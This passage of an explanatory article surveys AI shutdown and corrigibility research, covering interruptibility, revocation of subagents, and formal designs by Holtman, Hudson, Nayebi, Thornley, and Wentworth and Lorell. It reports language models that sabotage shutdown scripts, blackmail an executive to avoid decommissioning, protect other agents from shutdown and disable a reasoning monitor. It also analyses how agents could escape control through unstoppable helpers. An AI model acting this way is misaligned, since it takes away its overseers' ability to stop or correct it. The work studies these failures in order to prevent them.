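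*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for software that runs many agents, requires that a delegated agent's lifetime not exceed the lifetime its parent received. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that lets each agent it launches run for at most 60 seconds and checks twice a second for agents that have run over. By contrast, OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, puts no time limit on the agents it launches unless the user sets one, according to *Agent coordination* in its documentation.

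Expiry also stops useful work when contact fails. If authorisation lasts an hour, a two-hour network failure halts all 1,000 workers for at least an hour. Authorisation that lasts a day would keep them working, but the 10 workers that missed an abort could then grow to about 168 million before their authorisation expired.

Stopping an agent can be dangerous. When stopping would cause serious loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing what the agent may do instead of ending its authority. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a program may start a new task when an agent's regular signal stops. It recommends disabling such triggers before stopping the agent, and having a trusted replacement take over any service that must continue.

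Something also has to enforce the expiry. An online service can refuse an agent whose authorisation has run out, but this only protects services that check the expiry time. A nanomachine doesn't need a service's permission to copy itself, so its timer has to be built in. If a copying error breaks the timer, all copies descended from that machine inherit the fault.

### What agents learn from interruptions

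Operators who often stop an agent during training may teach it to avoid being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for a route through a workshop and 7 for a route around it. In the workshop, people stop it half the time, and it then gets no reward. If it learns from its average reward, it values the workshop route at 5 and goes around. It has learned to avoid the people who can stop it, though nobody gave it that goal.

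In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if it doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) says the agent should learn a policy that would eventually be optimal if it were never interrupted again. It should learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

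Q-learning, a standard learning method, meets this definition if the agent keeps exploring enough. It moves its estimate of an action's value towards

*r* + γ max Q(*y*, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *y* is the next state, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The robot therefore judges the workshop by the *best* next action, which is to continue, and not by what happens when someone stops it. With γ = 1 it values the workshop route at 10 and keeps using it. A related method, SARSA, learns from the action that the agent actually takes next, interruptions included, so it needs a modification.

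Safe interruptibility concerns learning, and it assumes that the interruption works. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate policy that the designers chose, which could be a routine for winding down its work. The definition doesn't ensure that this routine has few lasting effects, or that an agent able to disable its interruption button won't do so for reasons unrelated to learning.

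El Mhamdi and colleagues show that safe interruptibility doesn't automatically carry over from individual agents to a group. In their example, Adam and Bob are in separate self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, so Adam stops braking. Adam can still take control at any time, but when it snows and he needs to slow down, he can't do so safely. Giving each car a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own would not solve this.

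For groups, they require that interruptions don't keep the agents from trying every action in every state infinitely often. They also require that, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the chance of interruption has no effect on what an agent learns next. Whether a group meets these conditions depends on what its members can see:

- If every agent sees everyone's actions, a suitable method such as Q-learning is enough, provided that the agents explore enough.
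- If agents see only their own actions, the same method can fail.
- If they also receive a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them, they can discard those steps and meet the conditions again.

A small game shows how the failure happens. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, and an interruption forces it to choose 1. Without interruptions, choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward 10% of the time. If people interrupt the second agent 90% of the time, this falls to 1%. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the drop, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

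The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, agents that can see the whole state, and a table of values for each agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work. The signal requirement is also hard to meet in a large system, because the signal has to cover every agent whose interruption could affect the others, including created agents the operators may not know about.

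### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. It told the models to allow the shutdown, gave them a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reported that codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time when they had been told to.

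Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials in their later study, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown fell only from 72% to 67% when the instruction specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

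| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. Google DeepMind concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, but that unclear instructions could still cause accidents. It did not claim that its wording would work in other settings.

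A commenter on these results objected that the original concern was that a model would see shutdown as an obstacle to its task, not that it would have a drive to survive. The commenter added that developers can't anticipate every such conflict in their instructions. Another participant distinguished between protecting one particular task and a general habit of self-preservation, and thought the tests showed only the first. The commenter's point holds for the simple maximiser that disables its button to finish a task worth 10. It has no drive to survive either, and it too would comply once it had finished. The results therefore count against a strong survival drive in these models, but they don't refute the original concern. They also show that clear priorities can outweigh the incentive to resist shutdown in a simple test.

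*The Law of Stop* reports that in an Anthropic study, leading models in a simulated company blackmailed the executive responsible for their planned decommissioning in 79% to 96% of runs.

Other studies test whether agents can stop halfway through ordinary work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six models during long tasks on websites, sometimes to withdraw part of the request. Even capable agents often continued to act on outdated assumptions. This looks more like a failure to keep track of changes than resistance, but either can make an abort fail. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents stop entirely when the system they are working on signals them to.

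### Whether delegated agents stop with their coordinator

A coordinator may shut down when told to but leave other agents running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a risk of any system whose agents can launch others, and says the stop signal should pass down to the launched agents. When OpenClaw restarts after an accidental interruption, it deliberately resumes unfinished agents once the original operator's authority is back in place, but it treats an explicit stop as final.

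In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured whether the pause, cancel and time-limit controls in widely used agent software prevent further actions. Zhu and Wang, writing two months later, report that research on such controls has found tasks that kept running after a cancellation or time limit, tasks that ran again, and effects that leaked between neighbouring agents.

Their paper explains how this can happen even if every component reports success. A coordinator places a job in a remote queue and reserves the resources for it. The operators then cancel the task, withdraw the coordinator's credentials and see its program exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker can still carry it out. Stopping every worker the coordinator ever used isn't a good solution, because some may also be working for someone else. *VERA* (2026) likewise requires an agent to stay active if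 it has another valid source of authority, and to stop if it has none, even if it belongs to a different organisation.

As a remedy, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, first end the coordinator's authority and then place a barrier at every service where its remaining jobs could take effect. The system reports success only when it can account for all of those jobs. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operators wait. In their tests, a delayed job still took effect in both runs that used only cancellation, and in one that ended the coordinator's authority without adding barriers. The barriers blocked the job in both runs that used them. The system also rejected it after a restart and when an outdated process tried to continue.

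These tests used software with scripted jobs, so they don't show whether an AI agent would choose to continue after learning that its coordinator had stopped. Some indirect evidence suggests that agents may not accept one another's shutdown. *Where Control Breaks in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, an account in the trade publication SSON, reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found advanced models acting to protect other agents from shutdown. Zhu and Wang's barriers would help in that case too, as long as every action the agents attempt passes through a service that has one. The barriers don't undo anything the agents did before they were in place, so even when the shutdown is reliable, operators still need a separate plan for the abort.

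## Making an agent build only correctable agents

Barriers and expiry times are external limits, and they stop created agents only where the operators have put them in place. Designers could also try to give the first agent a goal that keeps it from ever building anything uncorrectable. The 2015 paper lists this as its fourth desideratum, and designs that meet the others often fail to meet it.

### Utility indifference

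Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S the one that should guide it after someone presses the shutdown button. Under utility indifference, an agent that has taken action *a* receives a compensation θ(*a*) if the press comes:

θ(*a*) = E[U_N | unpressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*].

If the probability of a press is *p*, the action's total score is

*p* × (E[U_S | pressed, *a*] + θ(*a*)) + (1 − *p*) × E[U_N | unpressed, *a*] = E[U_N | unpressed, *a*].

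The probability *p* has dropped out, as intended, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. But U_S has dropped out too, so the agent ignores what its actions lead to after a press.

Suppose the agent can build a helper worth 6 to its task, or 5 with a receiver that lets the operators stop it. If someone presses the button, U_S is −20 if the helper keeps running and 0 if it stops. Without the receiver, the compensation is 6 − (−20) = 26, so the agent ends up with −20 + 26 = 6 after a press, the same as if no one had pressed the button. With the receiver, it gets 5 in both cases. The agent therefore leaves the receiver out, because the compensation offsets all the damage that the helper does. If the receiver didn't reduce the helper's value, the agent would be indifferent between including it and leaving it out.

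Carey and Everitt list related gaps. A utility-indifferent agent need not maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown or make sure it receives the right instruction.

### Causal indifference

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, who also devised the quantiliser, proposed a version now called causal indifference. It scores an action by what would happen if someone set the button from outside. A simple way to write the objective is

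(1 − *w*) × E[U_N | do(unpressed), *a*] + *w* × E[U_S | do(pressed), *a*],

where the designers fix the weight *w* in advance. Influencing the operators doesn't help the agent, because both terms set the button's state by intervention. But the second term makes the agent consider what follows a press. With *w* = 0.5, the helper without a receiver scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −7, and the helper with one scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. The agent now pays for the receiver, and would do so for any *w* above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

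This result requires U_S to include a loss for the runaway helper. If U_S depended only on whether the first agent had switched off, the −20 would disappear and the agent would leave the receiver out again. The weight also has a drawback, because an agent with *w* = 0.5 prepares for a press as though it had a 50% chance of happening, even if the operators press the button once in a thousand days.

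Carey and Everitt also point out that the agent has no incentive to inform people properly. If it notices that its helper is poisoning a river, telling the operators may lead them to press the button, but the objective gives the agent no credit for that.

Their own definition, shutdown instructability, covers created agents directly. It separates the agent's decision to obey from the event of shutdown, which happens only when the system *and any subagents* have stopped. An agent that has already launched an unstoppable helper can then decide to obey and still fail. The definition has three conditions:

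- *Obedience*: if someone sets the instruction to "shut down", the shutdown happens with certainty.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever the human's information implies that continuing would be worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: the expected value of shutting down, for the human, is never below zero. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

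Together these conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system then stops. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always shut down, and caution keeps the value of always shutting down at zero or above. But the definition doesn't explain how to produce this behaviour. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no known algorithm gave systems an incentive to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

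### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a modified form of utility indifference in a simulated car factory. The agent builds ten cars per time step. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns it 1. People press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. It plans perfectly because it predicts the future with a copy of the simulator. Without any correction, it lobbies for delay whenever it can.

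Holtman's correction is a single payment at the moment of the press:

*f* = V_N − V_S.

V_N is what the agent could have received from then on under the normal reward, and V_S is what it can receive under the new one. The first term replaces what the agent loses, and the second cancels what it is about to gain. With this compensatory reward, the agent stopped lobbying, even when one lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

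As with ordinary utility indifference, the corrected agent plans as though nobody will press the button. In one run, it halted production to improve the petrol line just before the button press, and never used the improvement. In another, it would not give up one car to save the equipment it would need to build electric cars later.

Holtman then let the agent build a second petrol line and create another agent to run it. The original agent could choose whether the new one would obey a stop signal or ignore it, and both options cost the same.

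| Design of the first agent | Line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either | No |
| Full correction and a preparedness penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The uncorrected agent chooses the stoppable line because it foresees that ten petrol cars a step will lose it 20 after the press. The full correction, which stops the agent from lobbying, cancels that loss along with everything else that follows the press, so it also removes the agent's reason to build a stoppable line.

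The preparedness penalty restores the incentive to build a stoppable line. The agent loses 10,000 in any state from which an agent with the post-press reward could earn less than 5. An unstoppable line would create such a state, so the agent avoids building one. The last design applies only 90% of the correction, which makes the agent's total after a press 0.9 V_N + 0.1 V_S. The agent therefore cares slightly about what happens after a press and builds the stoppable line. But it also loses a little from each press, and it spends two steps lobbying for delay.

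The penalty has a threshold, so a small enough helper can avoid it. Suppose the unstoppable line made only two petrol cars a step. After the press, it would subtract 4 from the reward while the main line added 10 from electric cars. The total would be 6, which avoids the penalty, and the agent would be indifferent again. Holtman describes a similar gap for a created agent that builds only petrol engines. The post-press reward counts finished cars, so none of these designs gives the agent a reason to make the engine builder stoppable.

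For such cases, Holtman expects that capable agents will want to keep control of their helpers anyway, because they may need to assign them new tasks. His conclusion that the design meets the fourth desideratum depends on this assumption, which he does not prove. Control would also belong to the agent that created the helpers, so the operators would have it only while that agent worked properly and stayed in contact.

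He suggests additional measures, such as making components with stop functions cheaper than those without. Penalising the agent directly for unstoppable helpers would require defining "created by the agent" and "stopped", which is hard in some cases. For example, the agent might subsidise a hobby club where people build engines for its cars. It is unclear whether an order to stop petrol production means that the agent should disband the club.

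An agent may also replace itself with something less correctable. Holtman's simulation includes a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it creates a successor without the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the number of cars needed to just over 5,000. Holtman warns that with a very large penalty, the agent might put great effort into protecting its reward function from meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it with a barely credible threat to change that function.

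### The dispute over the simulation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a rival design in which two internal subagents hold vetoes, objected that Holtman's agent would create successors that resist shutdown. He argued that until the shutdown button is pressed, the agent maximises its normal reward as if it will continue forever, so it has no reason to keep the option of switching goals or to build that option into its successors. Wentworth expected to find an error in the proof that the agent does develop an incentive to build it in, but he had spent only about an hour on the paper and had not found one.

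A defender of Holtman pointed to the simulation, in which the agent with the preparedness penalty chooses the stoppable line. So anyone who thinks the design fails must believe the simulator has a bug or misrepresents the problem. The defender offered to program any small world in which Wentworth thought the agent would choose the unstoppable helper.

Wentworth remained sceptical. He thought that the many time steps made mistakes harder to see, and that it was unrealistic to assume the agent observes everything. He also complained that Holtman adds a new patch for each failure, which is a poor way to find a solution that works in unforeseen conditions. The defender agreed that the patches with large constants were unsatisfying.

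Wentworth's argument is correct about the correction alone. Holtman's own results show that an agent with only the correction is indifferent, and would choose the unstoppable line if it were even slightly cheaper. Adding the preparedness penalty fixes this in the case Holtman simulated, because it makes the agent's normal reward depend on what could happen after a button press. The small petrol line and the engine builder support Wentworth's broader complaint. In both cases the patch fails because the reward omits the harm or counts too little of it.

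### The corrigibility transformation

The economist Rubi Hudson avoids paying compensation altogether. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from any goal that doesn't itself value the agent's survival or the content of its goals, and turns it into a corrigible goal in four steps:

1. Make the agent care only about its immediate reward, and set the reward for each action to the long-term value that the agent itself predicts for that action under the original goal.
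2. Let the agent refuse updates, including shutdown, at no cost. Every action then comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
3. Give both versions the value predicted for the version that refuses.
4. Add a small bonus δ for the version that accepts.

The new reward for action *a* is therefore Q(*a*, refuse), plus δ if the agent accepts updates. Here Q is the predicted long-term value under the original goal.

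The first step isn't enough by itself. A short-sighted agent has no plans of its own to protect, but it would still earn a high reward for disabling the button, because doing so has a high predicted value under the original goal. The second step makes disabling the button wasteful, since the agent can refuse instead. Refusal is then the only form of resistance worth choosing, and the last two steps make it unattractive.

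The following table uses the earlier task, which is worth 10. The chance of shutdown is 0.2, disabling the button subtracts 1 from that value, and the bonus is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept shutdown | 8 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

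The agent now leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not anyone asks it to shut down. It also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't gain by altering its reward function while it acts.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as under the original goal until someone requests an update. The agent also lets people interrupt an action midway. The performance result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Another condition is that every way of blocking updates must lower the agent's score at least a little. If disabling the button didn't lower the score, both of the accepting actions in the table would score 10.5, and the agent would be indifferent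 between them.

In MONA, a human overseer predicts how useful an action will be and may reject a dangerous plan. Hudson's agent instead uses its own prediction and assumes that it will refuse every update, so it will choose plans without considering what would happen if people stopped them halfway. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests separate incentives for caution.

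### Passing corrigibility on

The basic transformation doesn't stop the agent from building uncorrectable helpers, and may even encourage it to. The agent values its actions as though it could refuse updates to itself, but the operators could still update or stop its helpers. It therefore values a helper that the operators can stop less than one they can't.

Hudson's recursive version removes this difference by letting the agent refuse updates to itself and to every agent descended from it. It then subtracts a penalty from the original goal for any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal (the set A_NRC). The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst values the agent could otherwise obtain, so no benefit can outweigh it. Finally, the designers apply the ordinary transformation to this penalised goal.

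Suppose that possible values in the example of the helper and the receiver run from −20 to 10. The penalty must then exceed 30. The value of the helper without a receiver falls from 6 to below −24, while the value of the one with a receiver stays at 5. The agent therefore builds the helper with a receiver, and accepts updates to it as well as to itself.

The theorem states that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof is short, because the agent never takes an action in A_NRC if the penalty exceeds any possible gain. The performance comparison uses the penalised goal, so it doesn't count whatever the agent loses by doing without uncorrectable helpers.

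Almost all the difficulty therefore lies in deciding which actions belong to A_NRC. Hudson assumes that the set is known, and says that a full definition of creating an agent is beyond the paper's scope. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss an agent that does no training itself, but launches someone else's finished model with a written instruction or persuades a company to build the helper. Armstrong's question about how to tell a created agent from a rolling boulder arises again.

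### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the basic transformation in three settings, none of which involved creating agents.

In the first, an agent in a grid world crossed two tiles that could shut it down, only one of which was an official channel for the operators. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial tile and accept shutdown from the official one. In the two versions where the official tile was active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of the training runs. This is about the maximum possible, because the tile sent its signal only 90% of the time. Agents trained with four other methods accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs.

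The most informative comparison is with the agents that could not refuse shutdown, which pressed the button that disabled the official channel in 63% and 80% of runs. Removing the option to refuse had led them to resist in another way, which supports the reasoning behind Hudson's second step.

In the second setting, an agent collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates, and the transformed ones accepted between 95% and 98%. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but accepted only 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents that could not refuse learned to stay away from the supervised fruit.

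The third experiment used three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it noticed the cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average. With the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, while the rate of cheating rose from 87% to 92%.

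This is weaker evidence than the grid worlds provide. The transformed goal was a sentence in the prompt that told the model to act as though it would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The drop may therefore reflect little more than the models following an explicit instruction. Hudson expects training models on transformed goals to work more robustly, but leaves that to future experiments.

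### Five ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds the protection out of several goals instead of one. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an assistant that can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a human's approval, or shut itself off. Its total utility is a weighted sum of five parts, in descending order of weight:

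1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if all the assistant's messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task*: the ordinary reward, which lies between −B and B.

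The weights must be far enough apart that lower parts can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 2 × 11 = 22 on deference. It can't gain on switch access, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. It could gain at most 2 × 6 = 12 on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, a total of 19. This is less than 22, so the assistant waits, however valuable the task.

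For the multi-step version, Nayebi adds an action that launches another agent, and requires every launched agent to be corrigible. The model meets this requirement by definition, because the launching action always gives the new agent the same five utilities. The theorem covers agents that launch others, but it doesn't show that an agent that could choose a new agent's utilities would pass on its own. If an agent could create a helper in some other way, the low-impact part might not prevent it, because that part uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which Armstrong's robot got around by building a second robot.

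The theorem allows for two kinds of error. The learned estimate of the total reward may be wrong by up to ε_model in any round, and the agent's plan may fall short of the best one by up to ε_ctrl. Over *T* rounds, the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)).

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward that comes one round later, and C is smaller when the safety margins between the weights are wider.

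These assumptions are demanding. Each safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, and the required gaps make S more than 4.5 times that weight. Together, these conditions require γ to be below 0.1, so the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The last factor in the bound then grows more than tenfold with each round and passes a billion by the tenth. For a project lasting more than a few rounds, the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

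Nayebi suggests using the framework as a guide to what developers should learn to measure, and doesn't present it as ready for current language models. The guarantee no longer holds if someone tampers with an agent's utilities after launch, which raises the harder problem of verifying arbitrary agents.

### Agents without preferences about when they shut down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley hopes to avoid most of these constructions by training agents to have a simpler kind of preference. These agents would have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, which ends when it shuts down. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers a 100-day life with more paperclips to one with fewer, but it has no preference between any 100-day life and any 200-day life, however many paperclips either contains.

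Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length of life is. It acts like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown. If disabling the button would mean making one fewer paperclip in a life of any length, it leaves the button alone. To train this, developers would lower the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, so that it learns to pick between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues report that the method worked in simple learning agents.

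Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable agents, but gives two reasons why POST-agents might do so in most cases. First, a perfect copy is easy to make, since the agent only has to copy a list of parameters, and the copy will have the same lack of preference about shutdown. Making a copy that has the same abilities but cares about survival would probably require training. The agent would then have an alignment problem of its own, and people could watch for that kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Second, a POST-agent won't use resources to make early shutdown less likely, so it won't use them to hide the agents it creates, and people will probably notice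 those agents.

Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on circumstances. An agent that can rent another company's model doesn't need to alter a copy of itself. Concealment may also take no effort, for example if nobody keeps a record of which agents are running. And if the agent also has preferences about what happens after it shuts down, then of two 100-day lives it would prefer the one in which a helper goes on making paperclips from day 101. Having no preference about its own shutdown gives it no reason to want that helper to stop.

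### Whether this is a problem of corrigibility at all

Before the work on the transformation, Hudson argued in *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) for dropping the fourth desideratum from the definition of corrigibility. The paper defines corrigibility only as a lack of resistance to having one's goals modified. A corrigible AI that builds an uncorrectable one may kill everybody, but so may a corrigible AI that diverts a huge asteroid towards the Earth or removes the oxygen from the atmosphere. Hudson classes all of these as failures of safe exploration, which means trying out actions without causing irreversible harm.

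The classification suggests that designers could change the whole utility function to favour reversible, low-impact outcomes, without singling out the creation of agents. According to Hudson, a ranking of end states can express that preference directly, but can't easily express a willingness to be modified. Hudson calls properties that are hard to express in this way "anti-natural" and wants research on corrigibility to concentrate on them. Utility indifference would then be worth reconsidering, since Hudson thinks people rejected it largely because of the agents that an indifferent AI might create. The method would still have other problems, such as an incentive to manipulate information.

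Readers mostly questioned other parts of the argument. When one asked where manipulation belongs, Hudson put it under safe exploration too, because its effects would be drastic and permanent. The reader then asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson replied that the tools for low-impact behaviour don't exist yet, but if they did, they could prevent manipulation for long enough to turn a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one.

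The same discussion questioned whether goals about history are so difficult, since developers can train a robot to do backflips even though no snapshot of the final state shows how many it has done. Hudson answered that the robot has to learn only some kinds of backflip, whereas an AI has to avoid every kind of manipulation. That answer also counts against treating created agents as a routine matter of safe exploration, because designers would have to rule out every way of creating an uncorrectable agent.

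The comparison with the asteroid is also weak because diverting an asteroid helps with very few tasks, while a helper that nobody can stop is useful for most of them. An agent will therefore often have a reason to build one. The proposed remedy is also vulnerable to created agents, since Armstrong's robot used one to escape its impact penalty.

Hudson's later paper adopts part of the earlier advice by putting the penalty for uncorrectable helpers into the base goal of the recursive version. But the option to refuse updates also has to extend to every created agent. Otherwise, an agent that accepts its own shutdown would still have a reason to keep the operators' signals from reaching its helpers, or to do without correctable helpers. Solving safe exploration separately would therefore not be enough, because how an agent treats its helpers depends partly on how the designers made it accept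 correction.

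## Two internal subagents that can each veto an action

The designs described so far give a single agent a goal that should make it build only correctable helpers. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) instead puts two agents with different goals inside one system and lets each block the other's plans. It addresses a toy problem close to the one in the 2015 paper, including that paper's requirement for agents the system creates.

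### How the vetoes work

The system takes a first action, which may be a large one, such as launching a team of agents. The operators then either press the button or leave it alone, and the system sees which they did before taking a second action.

Two internal subagents control both actions. The task subagent has a utility function u₁ for the ordinary job, and the shutdown subagent has a utility function u₂ that rewards stopping properly. They can negotiate and make binding contracts, but the system takes an action only if both agree to it. If either vetoes it, the system takes a default action the designers chose beforehand, such as doing nothing.

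Each subagent also plans as though someone will set the button from outside, whatever else happens:

- The task subagent maximises E[u₁ | do(unpressed)], given what it has observed.
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u₂ | do(pressed)], given the same observations.

Tom Everitt pointed out in a comment that this resembles causal indifference, one of the methods that Carey and Everitt analysed.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents are strong, idealised reasoners rather than soft optimisers, so each will look for the best plan for its own goal. Any restraint in the system comes from disagreement between the subagents.

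Suppose the system can build an agent to help with its task. The numbers below are invented. The first is what the task subagent expects if nobody presses the button, and the second is what the shutdown subagent expects if somebody does.

| First action | u₁ | u₂ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (the default) | 0 | 0 | The system does this after a veto |
| Build an agent that ignores the button | 10 | −5 | The shutdown subagent vetoes it |
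| Build an agent that obeys the button | 9 | 1 | Both subagents accept it |

Causal indifference takes a weighted sum of the two scores. With a weight of 10% on shutdown, the disobedient agent scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and the obedient one 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the system would build the disobedient one. The veto blocks that agent, and would still block it if its task score were 1,000.

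### Three claims about the design

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for three claims. The first is that each subagent gives up control when the button's state favours the other. Suppose shared control of the second action is worth 5 to each subagent and full control is worth 10. The task subagent can offer a contract that gives it full control if the button stays unpressed and gives the shutdown subagent full control if someone presses it. Since the task subagent plans as though nobody will press the button, it expects 10 instead of 5 and seems to give up nothing. The offer looks just as good to the shutdown subagent, so both accept. The system then shuts down if someone presses the button and otherwise continues its task.

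The second claim is that any first action they accept is at least as good as the default for both of them, because a subagent that expected a worse outcome would veto it. The system therefore has to keep shutdown possible while it works on the task.

The veto protects the shutdown subagent's score, which is not quite the same as ensuring obedience. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that an agent built purely to maximise u₁ could avoid a veto if it did not lower u₂. As with causal indifference, this would be the case if u₂ depended only on whether the original system had switched off. The disobedient agent could also avoid a veto if it came in a package with something else worth 6 to the shutdown subagent.

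Randomness creates a similar gap. Suppose the system builds the disobedient agent with probability *p* and the obedient one otherwise. The shutdown subagent's expected value is then −5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 6*p*, which is no worse than the default if *p* is at most 1/6.

The third claim is that neither subagent wants to influence the button. The task subagent plans as though nobody will press the button, so in the earlier example of a task worth 10, it would expect the full 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it. The shutdown subagent gains nothing by arranging a press that it already assumes will happen. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this claim. They think bets with outside agents, which don't reason in this way, might give the system a reason to manipulate the button.

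### Why vetoes alone are not enough

The do() operators are essential, because two subagents with vetoes can agree not to use their vetoes. In an earlier post, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza order. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can both do better by signing a contract in which each gives up some vetoes, so that the order can change from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

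*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an essay by Wentworth, applies this to the shutdown button. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, the button is pressed in 20 and unpressed in 80, of which 40 are good and 40 are mediocre. An agent with no preference between pressed and unpressed futures could still plan to cause a press in 10 of the mediocre futures and prevent one in 10 of the futures where the button would have been pressed, making those 10 good. The button is still pressed in 20 futures, but the number of good futures rises from 40 to 50.

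A reader asked why this would matter if the chance of a press stayed the same. In this example, the operators get an unwanted shutdown in 10 futures and fail to get a wanted one in another 10, so the button no longer gives them the choice, even if the totals balance. Wentworth suspected that causality was the key to ruling out such trades.

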